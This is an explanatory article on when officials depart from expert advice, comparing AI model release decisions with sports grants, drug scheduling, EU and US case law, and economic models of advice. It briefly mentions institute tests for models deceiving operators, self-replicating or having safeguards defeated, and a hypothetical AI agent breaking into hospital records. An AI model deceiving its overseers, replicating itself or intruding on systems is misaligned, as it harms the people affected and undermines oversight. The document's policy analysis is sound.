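# Political override of technical advice in public decisions on AI risk

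## Who advises, who decides, and what counts as an override

In many public decisions, experts advise and someone else decides. In a grant scheme for sports clubs, an officer scores each application against published criteria and sends the results to a minister, who chooses which clubs get the money. In artificial intelligence, a newer field, a government testing centre examines a model before its release and reports what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. A cabinet secretary may then have to decide whether the release goes ahead. The grants officer and the testers know the subject better than the person they advise, but the minister and the secretary answer to voters or to a president and sometimes decide differently. A political override is a decision by an elected official, or someone acting for one, that departs from the recommendation of the body responsible for expert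 advice.

### Adviser, decision-maker, reviewer

The adviser gathers evidence and usually recommends a course of action. The decision-maker chooses and is accountable for the choice. A reviewer, which may be an auditor, a court or a legislative committee, later checks whether the decision-maker had the power to decide, followed the rules and gave reasons. Reviewers do not usually remake the decision, so an auditor who finds that a minister passed over the best grant applications does not reallocate the grants.

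One person can hold two of these roles. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for determining which systems are "covered frontier models". Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. The director also helps to build the classified tests used to make that determination. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, objects that one official both sets the standard and verifies it, so nobody outside with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake. The arrangement also makes overrides hard to study, because an official who acts on their own assessment isn't overriding anyone's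 advice.

### Institutes, licences and merit lists

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and reports on their risks. Britain set up the first in November 2023. It planned to test whether models would help someone mount a cyberattack or acquire a weapon, whether determined users could get past their safeguards, and whether models could deceive their human operators or replicate themselves. The founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), said the institute would not be a regulator, certify any system as "safe" or hold responsibility for release decisions. According to the OECD, it became the model for institutes in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. Ministers renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025. The American body,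 a small unit of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It tests models under agreements with their developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that these three companies joined Anthropic and OpenAI in May 2026.

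Licensing goes further than testing because it bans an activity unless the government consents, as with the sale of a new medicine. The authority can attach conditions to its consent or withdraw it later. Neither Britain nor the United States has a licensing statute for AI models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the British framework. Trump's order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit. Companies may still need official consent in practice, which is known as de facto licensing. DiMolfetta's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers in June 2026 after the US government imposed export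 controls on them.

Grant officers produce a merit list by scoring every eligible application against the scheme's published criteria and ranking the results. They then work down from the top until the money runs out, and the score at that point is the cut-off. Sport Australia, a federal agency, ran a scheme for club facilities in 2018 that gave half its marks for community participation and a quarter each for community need and for project design and delivery, according to the Australian National Audit Office. A merit list amounts to a recommendation because it shows which projects the officials would fund and which they would turn down.

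### Five forms of departure

In a hypothetical country, a testing institute examines every new frontier model, and a technology minister can delay a model's release. The institute finds that one model helps people with no biology training through most of the steps of growing a dangerous virus. Its director recommends delaying the release until the developer repairs the safeguards.

In an open override, the minister allows the release, publishes the decision together with the institute's report advising against it, and explains that foreign models already offer the same help. Critics can then attack the reasoning, and the minister has to defend it.

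A minister who wants to avoid an open disagreement can try to get the advice changed before it is final. Suppose an aide phones the director while the report is in draft and mentions that the company expects good news by Friday, and the final version recommends release with monitoring. This is altered advice, and the file now shows the adviser and the minister in agreement. The file would look the same if nobody had given an order and the director had guessed what the minister wanted. The Australian National Audit Office considers it poor practice to instruct an agency what to recommend, and also for an agency to recommend what it takes to be the preferred result. Drafts also change for good reasons, as when testers repeat their experiment, discover that the volunteers had been relying on a textbook, and soften the recommendation. Legitimate and improper changes differ only in why the text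 changed, and a reviewer will usually need the emails to find that out.

Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's records, and by evening the minister has ordered the company to withdraw it. The minister has not consulted the institute, which would have needed three weeks to test the agent. This is a bypass, a decision that an official makes without asking the expert body or before it has reported. The order may be sensible, but it is not based on any expert finding, and the minister will already have a public position to protect when the institute reports.

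Advice is withheld when it exists but the public or the legislature may not see it. For example, an institute might recommend against releasing a model, and the minister might approve it and classify the report, so that parliament hears only that the government took expert advice. Outsiders then cannot tell whether the minister followed the advice. There can be honest reasons for secrecy, since a full account of how testers broke a model's safeguards would show others how to break them. Governments already differ in how much they disclose. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed an account that CAISI had been told to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. In London, the Prime Minister's Office published a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) one day after its date, although it contained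 the unwelcome warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times article *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

A minister cannot override advice that contains no recommendation. If an institute reports only that novice volunteers completed eleven of fourteen steps and that testers defeated the safeguards in six hours, one minister could approve the model and another refuse it without either going against the advice. The British institute's founding terms point to advice of this sort, and there is a reasonable argument for it. Testers can measure what a model does, but how much danger a country should accept for how much benefit is a different kind of question, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee leaves to the government, accountable to Parliament. The drawback is that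 nobody can check whether the findings affected the decision. A threshold announced in advance would largely solve this problem. If the government has already declared that any model that takes novices past step ten must wait, a result of eleven amounts to a recommendation to delay. The committee listed the missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds first among the ten gaps it identified.

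### What it takes to measure an override rate

The override rate is the share of decisions that depart from the expert recommendation. To calculate it, a researcher needs a recommendation that the adviser settled before the decision, a record of what the official decided, and a list of all the cases, including those in which the adviser and the official agreed. Journalists report the disagreements, so press coverage gives a number of overrides but no total to divide it by.

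Even with good records, the override rate depends on which decisions are in the denominator. Suppose the institute has advised on 20 models, recommending release for 16 and delay for 4. The minister holds back one of the 16 and releases three of the 4. The minister has then departed from advice in four of 20 decisions, or 20 per cent. But the minister has overridden 75 per cent of the warnings and only about 6 per cent of the clearances. Of the 18 models now on the market, three, or 17 per cent, were released against advice. All these figures are correct, but quoting one without saying which decisions it covers can make the same minister look reckless or dutiful.

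A simple count of this kind mostly captures open overrides. It records altered advice as agreement, which lowers the override rate. In the first round of the Australian sports scheme, 9 of the 224 successful projects (4 per cent) were missing from the list the minister received, but 91 (41 per cent) were missing from the list the agency's board had endorsed before the minister's office sent over its own choices. A count based on the adviser's files misses bypasses because the adviser has no file on them. A count based on the register of decisions includes them, but with no advice to compare. Researchers without clearance cannot see withheld advice, and no researcher can score findings that name no preferred decision. A low override rate may therefore mean that the minister trusts the experts, that the experts have learned to guess what the minister wants, or that the awkward cases never reach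 the experts.

### Departing from advice and being wrong

Comparing two documents can show whether a decision departed from advice, but not whether the departure was a mistake. People often treat these as the same question. Experts can be wrong, or they can be right about everything within a remit that is too narrow for the decision. An institute that tests a model only for misuse will not assess its benefit to hospitals that want to use it to find security flaws in their own software, so a minister who weighs that benefit is doing something the institute could not. A minister who accepts all advice will never override it, but will repeat every error the advisers make.

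Outcomes are a poor guide here because, if the danger is rare and severe, most reckless approvals will turn out harmless and most refusals will leave no evidence of what they prevented. Reviewers tend to ask instead whether the official relied on a consideration that the rules allow and said so at the time. The Australian auditors took this approach, comparing the minister's awards with the scheme's published criteria rather than trying to work out which clubs would have made the best use of the money.

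Departures from technical advice can make policy riskier or more cautious. With AI, the usual worry is that they will make it riskier. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), some critics fear that officials will alter or mute the American centre's findings to suit the technology industry. But a minister who expects to be blamed for an accident has a strong reason to refuse a model that the testers have cleared, as does a government in dispute with the model's developer. A single override rate counts both kinds of departure, so a rise in the rate is not by itself evidence that politics has made AI policy laxer.

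### Why grant schemes make a useful comparison

Researchers studying political override of advice on AI risk can learn from grants for changing rooms and floodlights, where the evidence is much better. Sport Australia received 2,056 applications in one round and gave each eligible one a score out of 100. By May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, the American testing centre had completed a little over 40 evaluations, and an evaluation need not end in a recommendation. Two or three unusual cases can swing any rate calculated from so few. An auditor with about 2,000 cases can look for patterns, such as whether projects with equal scores fared differently in different electorates.

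Auditors can also read the files. The Australian team examined emails and grants system data, interviewed agency staff, and used statutory powers to take evidence, including sworn testimony, from two people who had worked in the minister's office. This let them compare the board's list with the one that reached the minister and detect altered advice that the final paperwork would have hidden. The Queensland Audit Office's *Awarding sports grants*, a shorter exercise than a full audit, used interviews, data and approval records to examine that state's schemes. No reviewer has yet published anything comparable on decisions about AI models.

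Decisions about AI models differ greatly from decisions about sports grants. Grant applicants compete for a fixed sum, so a minister who funds a weak project must drop a stronger one, whereas approving one AI model does not prevent the approval of another. Clubs have members who vote in the local electoral district, but AI developers are few, rich and concentrated, so a minister is unlikely to favour or punish one in order to win a particular seat. A grant score measures how well an application fits criteria that the government itself wrote, while a model evaluation is an attempt to discover a fact about the world, and the British government conceded from the start that evaluations might not reveal the full limits of a model's capabilities. Much of the AI evidence is also secret, for reasons that do not apply to sports grants. Finally, a badly chosen clubhouse wastes a known amount of money,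 but a model is difficult to control once its developer has let anyone download it, as the Commons committee observed.

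## When the law lets officials depart from expert advice

An official who rejects expert advice is usually acting lawfully. Legislatures decide in each statute how much weight the advice carries, so a minister may be free to ignore one committee but unable to act without another. Courts then review how the official uses the discretion the statute leaves.

### From free to bound discretion

The law constrains officials least when it lets them ignore expert advice. Under the US Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs most of the outside panels that advise federal agencies, a panel's function "should be advisory only", and the agency or officer decides every matter the panel considers. An agency head can do the opposite of what a panel unanimously recommends, provided the decision satisfies the ordinary rules for agency action.

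A slightly tighter rule requires the official to seek advice before deciding, which prevents a bypass but still allows an open override. Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 sorts controlled drugs into three classes with different penalties, and the home secretary may not put a change of class before Parliament "except after consultation with or on the recommendation of the Advisory Council", a body of scientists, doctors and others with relevant experience. In 2008 the council advised leaving cannabis in the lowest class. The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, moved it up a class anyway, which the Act allowed because she had consulted the council. Australia's federal grant rules, revised in 2024, also require written advice from officials before a minister approves a grant.

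European Union medicines law also requires the decision-maker to explain departures from expert advice. The European Medicines Agency gives an opinion on whether a drug should go on sale, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides. The Commission has 15 days from receiving the opinion to prepare a draft decision. If the draft departs from the opinion, the Commission must "annex a detailed explanation of the reasons for the differences" and send it to the national authorities and the applicant. A company refused approval despite the agency's support would then have both the agency's and the Commission's reasons when deciding whether to sue.

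Under a one-way veto, an official may refuse what the experts recommend but may not approve what they reject. Australia's National Health Act 1953 stops the health minister from adding a medicine to the national list of subsidised drugs unless the Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee has recommended it. The committee compares each drug's effectiveness and cost with those of the alternatives. A minister who thinks a recommended drug is too expensive can still decline to list it. American trade law has a similar rule. The International Trade Commission, an expert agency, can bar imports that infringe US patents, and section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 gives the president 60 days to disapprove the order "for policy reasons". If the commission finds no infringement, the president cannot use the section to impose a ban. President Obama's trade representative used the veto in 2013 to overturn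 a ban on some older iPhones and iPads.

Australia's one-way veto stops a minister from subsidising a drug that the committee thinks is poor value, but it does not help patients when the minister refuses a drug the committee backed. It also gives a minister who cannot overrule a rejection a reason to seek a friendlier committee. Australian critics saw such an attempt in 2001, when the health minister appointed a former drug-industry lobbyist to the committee.

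Officials have the least room to depart from expert advice when the legislature gives the decision to the expert body. The US Federal Reserve sets interest rates itself, so the president has no recommendation to override. A president who wants lower rates can argue for them in public, choose new governors as seats fall vacant, or try to dismiss sitting governors, who serve fourteen-year terms "unless sooner removed for cause by the President". In August 2025 President Trump tried to remove one governor, Lisa Cook, over alleged mortgage fraud before she took office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave Cook in office while she contested the removal, because the president had not given her the notice and hearing that the statute required.

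### Ministerial directions in Britain

Britain has a written procedure for ministers who want to spend public money against advice. A department's most senior civil servant, the permanent secretary, is normally also its accounting officer and answers personally to Parliament for its spending. The accounting officer applies four tests from *Managing Public Money*, the Treasury's rulebook. The officer checks whether the department has legal authority to spend the money (regularity), whether the spending meets Parliament's standards of conduct (propriety), how the plan compares with the alternatives, including doing nothing (value for money), and whether the department can carry it out properly and on time (feasibility).

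*Ministerial Directions*, the government's online collection, sets out what happens when a plan fails an accounting officer's tests. The officer first tries to resolve the problem with the minister. If the minister decides to go ahead anyway, the officer should ask for a formal written direction, which makes the minister responsible for the choice and lets the officer carry it out without endorsing it. In April 2022 the Home Office's permanent secretary, Matthew Rycroft, told the home secretary, Priti Patel, that there was too little evidence of a deterrent effect to show that sending asylum seekers to Rwanda was value for money. Patel openly overrode this advice by directing him to proceed, and the government published both letters.

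Since 2011 the government's policy has been to publish directions unless the matter must stay confidential. It published none between 2011 and 2014. The collection has entries for 2015 and 2016, none for 2017, and at least one for every year from 2018 to 2026. According to an earlier government answer to the House of Lords, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, the government had published 41 directions since April 2011, 38 of them requested by permanent secretaries or their acting replacements.

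Ministerial directions rose sharply during the pandemic, according to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, considered the increase understandable because ministers had to act so fast, but it also found that Parliament paid less attention to each direction as the number grew. That weakens the procedure, because a published direction constrains a minister mainly through the questions that follow.

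The published total of directions is not enough to calculate an override rate. It leaves out confidential directions, and in March 2026 a Treasury minister, James Murray, would not tell a member of Parliament whether ministers had issued any since July 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Ministerial Powers*, 2026). Nobody publishes the number of plans that accounting officers questioned and ministers then dropped or fixed, so the rate also lacks a denominator. The tests concern spending, too, so a minister who rejects safety advice at no cost to the department does not need a direction.

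### What courts require

In December 1998 the EU's Council of ministers banned four antibiotics that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to people, making related human medicines less useful. One of the four was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. Denmark had already banned it, and that July the EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition had concluded that it posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence that resistance could pass from animals to humans, but the committee replied that the study added nothing new. Pfizer sued to overturn the EU ban, arguing among other things that the Council had reached a different conclusion from its own scientists.

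The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, dismissed the case in September 2002 (Times Higher Education, 2002). Segnana (2002) sets out the reasoning in *The Precautionary Principle*. The committee's role was to analyse the facts so that the Council could make an informed decision, and its opinion was not binding. But an institution that disregards such an opinion must give reasons that are at least as scientifically rigorous as the opinion itself. The Council met this standard partly because it had drawn on the committee's own analysis and reached a different conclusion about what to do.

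The court gave scientists the task of estimating how likely and how serious a harm would be, and political institutions the task of deciding how much risk society should accept. Under the precautionary principle, which allows protective measures before the science is settled, the Council could act without conclusive proof, but not on conjecture. The court held that committee members had scientific legitimacy, but that this "is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". Weimer and Pisani read the passage as protecting political judgement within legal limits.

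The court was less strict about the rat experiment. It held that the committee's curt reply was not a scientific opinion, because the committee had given no reasons and had not followed its own procedure. The Council could therefore act without a proper opinion only in exceptional circumstances. The court found that such circumstances existed, because the earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's comments had informed the institutions well enough. Segnana calls this lenient but approves of the overall approach. The precautionary principle supported a ban that the scientists had thought unnecessary. A ruling like this would be less help to an official who approved a product that the scientists thought dangerous, because the principle would not support that decision.

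European courts have applied these conditions unevenly. The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* criticises the later *Gowan* ruling, about restrictions on a fungicide, for endorsing the *Pfizer* conditions without checking whether the Commission had met them. In other cases judges have examined the science closely, and they can strike down a decision that followed expert advice if they find a serious error in that advice. *Titanium dioxide*, by the law firm Altius, describes one such case. In 2020 the Commission classified a common white pigment as a suspected carcinogen on the advice of the EU chemicals agency's risk committee. The General Court struck the classification down in 2022 because of how the committee had used a central study, and the Court of Justice later upheld that ruling.

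American courts look at whether the stated reason was the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census against the advice of Census Bureau experts. They expected the question to discourage some households from responding, and they thought existing government records would give better data on citizenship. Ross said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

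One majority of the Supreme Court held that Ross could reject the bureau's preference, because the evidence was uncertain and he had weighed it and explained his choice. A different majority, with Chief Justice Roberts the only member of both, found that the voting-rights explanation "seems to have been contrived". Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question from his first weeks in office and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The court sent the decision back, and the government soon dropped the question for 2020. Officials may still have unstated political motives, as long as the reason they do state is genuine. The challengers won because a lower court had ordered the department to hand over documents beyond its official file, without which the explanation would have looked ordinary. Judges allow such orders only when they have strong grounds to suspect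 bad faith.

In the Save Stonehenge case of 2021, the English High Court cancelled the approval of a road tunnel near the monument because of gaps in what the minister had considered. The planning inspectors who examined the scheme, a tunnel of about two miles, had recommended refusal because of the damage to the World Heritage Site. The transport secretary, Grant Shapps, approved it after judging the harm to be less serious, in line with advice from Historic England, the government's heritage adviser. The judge, David Holgate, accepted that Shapps could disagree with the inspectors on that point. But the briefing from officials had not covered the effect on every individual heritage asset, so Shapps could not have weighed them all as planning policy required. Shapps had also failed to weigh alternatives such as a longer tunnel.

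The victory was temporary because the court had only required the government to make its decision properly. The government approved the road again in 2023 and the courts upheld that approval, but a new government dropped the project in 2024 because of its cost. Ministers now want more freedom to make decisions of this kind. *The Simplification and Agency of Government*, a British government paper, promises guidance that ministers may properly act on a tenable legal argument even when the legal risk is high. It also notes that the government has limited how many times opponents can try to bring a court challenge against nationally significant infrastructure projects.

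### How far a US president controls expert agencies

For most of the past century, Congress protected some American expert agencies by forbidding the president to dismiss their leaders without cause. In February 2025, Trump signed an order meant to end their independence in practice (Federal Register, 2025). It requires independent agencies to submit significant regulations to the White House for review before publication. It also allows the White House budget director to set performance standards for agency heads and to stop them spending money on particular activities, where the law permits. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

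Another provision makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on every executive branch employee. An agency's toxicologists may still conclude that a chemical causes a certain number of cancers a year. But if the statute bans chemicals that pose an "unreasonable" risk, the White House can determine the result by deciding what "unreasonable" means, without changing the toxicologists' report.

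Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six Supreme Court justices held that this protection was unconstitutional because officers who exercise the president's executive power must be removable at will. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision on which Congress had relied when it designed independent agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The court has so far made an exception only for the Federal Reserve,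 which it justified in the Cook case by the history of the early national banks.

Three justices dissented and asked what would happen to lower-ranking officials and civil servants. The majority left that question open, along with whether Congress can protect a body that "exercises no part of the executive power". According to the Congressional Research Service, the majority's view is that an agency exercises executive power when it makes rules for private parties, judges cases against them or sues them in the government's name. A body that only tests products and reports its findings does none of these things, so Congress might have more freedom to protect a purely advisory institute than a regulator. However, the court has not said so, and its reasoning about presidential control is broad.

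The power to remove an agency's head at will does not let a president simply replace the agency's findings. Many statutes assign a decision to the agency head, and lawyers disagree about whether the president may dictate that decision or may only fire an agency head who refuses to make it. Either way, the agency must give reasons that can hold up in court. Departments that were never independent have long worked under direct political control, as when the health secretary overruled the Food and Drug Administration on emergency contraception in 2011. *Slaughter* extends the threat of dismissal to commissions that Congress had tried to shield from it. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still impose procedures, such as a minimum number of members for a vote or a supermajority that requires votes from the minority party. Both would slow the agency down, and the Senate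 could stop its work entirely by refusing to confirm new members.

### The legal position of AI advice

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to support enforcement of its rules on general-purpose models. The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model is capable enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules for systemic risk. An alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. After informing a board of national representatives, the Commission may then request documents, evaluate the model, and require the developer to reduce the risk or even withdraw the model from the market.

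The word "may" leaves the Commission free to do nothing about an alert. The article on alerts does not require it to give reasons for inaction, whereas the medicines rules require reasons when it departs from the agency's opinion. The Commission can also act without an alert, so the panel can neither force action nor prevent it. If the Commission restricted a model against the panel's published view, the developer could challenge the decision in court and cite *Pfizer*. If it ignored an alert, finding someone with a right to sue would be much harder, because the law does not require it to make any decision in response. The panel's main protection is that a statute guarantees its existence and its independence from developers.

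Ministers created and renamed the British AI Security Institute without an Act of Parliament, and no statute obliges them to consult it or answer its findings. Courts expect a minister to make reasonable inquiries before using a legal power, but ministers have no statutory power over the release of AI models, so there is usually no such decision to challenge.

The American centre was also originally set up by the Commerce Department rather than by Congress. Executive Order 14409 assigns the director of the National Security Agency to identify covered frontier models, and a president can amend or revoke an executive order at any time. Such orders also commonly state, as the February 2025 order does, that they create no rights enforceable in court. The government relied on export-control law when it restricted models in its June 2026 order to Anthropic. That law does not require an opinion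 from the testing centre, and Congress exempted most decisions under it from the kind of judicial review that exposed the pretext in the census case.

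## Models and experiments on why politicians depart from advice

Two ministers with the same legal powers can receive the same warning from the same testers and decide differently. Economists have built formal models of why this happens, and political scientists have run experiments on serving politicians. A simple calculation about one safety test shows why outsiders struggle to tell the reasons apart.

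### The same release for different reasons

Suppose one AI model in ten is dangerous, and a test flags 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. Of 1,000 models, the test flags 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and 90 of the 900 safe ones. A flagged model is therefore dangerous with probability 80/170, or about 0.47.

Whether an official should block a flagged model depends on the loss from each mistake. Let L_b be the loss from blocking a safe model and L_r the loss from releasing a dangerous one. If the probability of danger is p, blocking has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_b and releasing has an expected loss of p × L_r. Blocking is right when p exceeds L_b/(L_b + L_r). With L_b = 1 and L_r = 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. If 80 of 170 flagged models are dangerous, p is about 0.47, so the official should block. Blocking all 170 would give a total loss of 90,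 and releasing them all would give a total loss of 800.

Suppose the developer has hinted at a well-paid job that the official would lose by blocking the model. If this raises L_b from 1 to 10, the threshold becomes 0.5 and the official releases the model. But another official might set L_b at 10 for an honest reason, such as the model's value to hospitals. A third might accept the testers' estimates of the losses but believe that only one model in 100 is dangerous, which lowers the probability that a flagged model is dangerous to about 0.07.

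| Official | L_b | L_r | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the testers' view | 1 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.09 | Block |
| Wants the job | 10 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.50 | Release |
| Values the benefit to hospitals | 10 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.50 | Release |
| Thinks danger is rare | 1 | 10 | 0.07 | 0.09 | Release |

An outsider who sees only the flag and the release cannot tell the last three officials apart. Recorded reasons help because they commit the official to a loss or a probability that others can compare with the next decision. An official who released one company's model to help hospitals should also release a rival's equally useful model after the same test result. Officials can invent reasons, as the commerce secretary did in the census case, but an invented reason gets harder to sustain over many decisions.

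The same arithmetic explains excessive caution. A model that passes the test is still dangerous with probability 0.02/(0.02 + 0.81), or about 0.024. An official who expects blame for any accident might set L_r at 50. That lowers the threshold to about 0.02, so the official would block models that the testers had cleared.

### How disagreement blurs advice

The calculation assumes that the official receives an honest and exact report. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser and a decision-maker who want somewhat different things. The adviser, who is better informed, sends a message to the decision-maker, whose action affects them both. The message does not itself affect either one's payoff, and the decision-maker cannot check it. The adviser ends up reporting, in effect, only a range within which the truth lies.

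In the standard example, the severity of a risk lies anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose the minister wants restrictions to match the severity, and the institute wants them 0.1 stricter. If the minister believed exact figures, the institute would exaggerate, so the minister discounts them. The institute can credibly convey only whether severity is below or above 0.3. The minister responds with the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. At a severity of exactly 0.3, the institute would like restrictions of 0.4, halfway between the two responses, so it gains nothing by misreporting. If the disagreement shrinks to 0.05, the institute can convey three ranges. If it grows to 0.25, the institute can convey nothing. The higher range is wider, so the minister learns less from a warning by a notably cautious adviser than from a reassurance.

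In this example the minister would do better to let the institute decide. The institute would always be 0.1 too strict for the minister, an average squared error of 0.01, compared with about 0.03 if the minister acts on the blurred advice. Deimen and Szalay (2017) show that the ranking can reverse when experts choose what to study. Experts who will make the decision themselves learn only which action they prefer, while experts who have to persuade someone else may gather information that is equally useful to both, in which case taking advice is better than delegating. By that logic, an AI institute that needs a minister's agreement has more reason to study a model's benefits as well as its dangers.

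The result also depends on the receiver being unable to check the message. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this case with an older line of models in which advisers can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. AI testing falls somewhere between the two, because a minister's staff could rerun a logged test but would struggle to check the testers' opinion of how much harm the result implies. Even advisers who agree with the decision-maker may shade their reports. In a model by the economist Stephen Morris, an adviser with the same goals as the decision-maker still hides the truth to protect a reputation. A tester who fears being seen as alarmist has the same motive to soften a finding.

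### When leaders follow voters against better information

Politicians also answer to voters, who usually know less than the politicians do. Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts modelled the consequences in 2001. In their model, an executive seeking re-election has private information about which of two policies is better, while voters lean towards one of them. Voters judge the executive's competence by the choice and, if they learn it before the election, by the result. Only an unpopular choice needs a visible success to vindicate it. The executive is therefore tempted to choose the popular policy, even when the private information favours the other, if voters are unlikely to learn how it turned out. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) summarises this as "When in doubt, do the popular thing."

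Leaders are most tempted to pander in a close contest, because one who is far ahead or far behind gains little from it. Canes-Wrone and Shotts later found a similar pattern among American presidents, according to Newswise. Presidents followed public opinion most closely as re-election approached, and those with approval ratings well above or below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions. In the 2001 model, a leader can also have an electoral incentive to adopt a policy that is both unpopular and bad for voters.

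Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), used a similar set-up to ask who should decide. An official makes two decisions in a row, each between two options, and knows which option is right. Voters know only which is more likely to be right. Some officials share the public's interests and others want the opposite, but all of them want to leave a legacy and to stay in office. Maskin and Tirole call an official who faces an election between the two decisions a "politician", and any official whom voters cannot remove a "judge".

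Suppose two decisions must be made, one before an election and one after. The popular option is right 60 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of officials share the public's interests. Voters deciding for themselves would get 1.2 of the two decisions right on average, and a judge who does not face re-election would get 1.4 right. A politician who cares more about keeping office than about the decision picks the popular option before the election and follows their own preferences afterwards, getting 1.3 right. In this model, such a politician can never do better than both the voters and the judge. A politician who cares more about the decision gets 1.44 right, because the election lets voters replace some of the officials who do not share their interests.

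Elections work much better when voters learn quickly whether the official chose well. If politicians value staying in office twice as much as getting their own way, voters need a better-than-even chance of learning the result before the election. Politicians may then choose the right option even when they personally want the other one, and the average rises to 1.7. Decisions about AI risk fit this condition poorly because their outcomes seldom show in time whether the official was right. Maskin and Tirole suggest that independent evaluators can keep voters better informed, but should not face election themselves because they would then pander too. Brazil's randomised audits of municipal spending applied a similar idea.

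### Which decisions suit unelected officials

Maskin and Tirole conclude that officials whom voters cannot remove should make decisions that need expensive research, that voters understand poorly, or whose results take a long time to appear. A politician who intends to do what is popular has no reason to pay for research into what is right. But they would leave the most important decisions, such as whether to go to war, to politicians, because the chance of a great legacy makes pandering less attractive, and elections then help to remove officials with the wrong aims. Releasing a frontier AI model is a technical decision with slow feedback and possibly enormous consequences, so their analysis supports giving it to unelected officials on some grounds and to politicians on others.

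*Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) reaches a similar conclusion about technical work by a different route. In its model, both kinds of official produce results through ability and effort, which nobody can observe separately. The bureaucrat wants to look as able as possible to future employers and professional peers, while the politician only needs results good enough to win re-election. When ability varies a lot between people, good results are stronger evidence of ability, so the bureaucrat works harder. The politician's chance of re-election then depends more on luck than on effort, so the politician works less. In the model's equations, with a small amount of random noise (a variance of 0.1), raising the variance of ability from 0.1 to 1 strengthens the bureaucrat's incentive from 0.50 to 0.91 and weakens the politician's from 0.89 to 0.38.

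Alesina and Tabellini cite British monetary policy, in which politicians choose the inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. A risk threshold that ministers announced in advance would divide the work on AI models in the same way. Their 2004 working paper adds that politicians are a better choice when small but powerful interests do not have large stakes in the outcome. In frontier AI, such interests have very large stakes.

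Both models depend on what the unelected officials want. The bureaucrat in Alesina and Tabellini's paper works hard to impress professional peers and future employers. For AI testers, those employers may include the companies whose models they test, which could reward leniency as well as skill. Maskin and Tirole's judge keeps the job whatever happens, but after *Slaughter* a president can now dismiss most American agency heads at will. This gives them some of a politician's incentives, though they don't face voters directly.

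Politicians may also keep tasks that voters would prefer them to delegate. Alesina and Tabellini consider a task that involves dividing benefits among three voters. The politician can win by giving half to each of two voters and nothing to the third, and can then work less hard. A bureaucrat instructed to divide the benefits equally would usually serve the voters better, but the politician wants to keep the task because it helps win elections.

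### Testing the case for political override

Defenders of political override argue that risk decisions involve value judgements, that elected officials have the public's consent to make them, and that experts have interests and make errors of their own.

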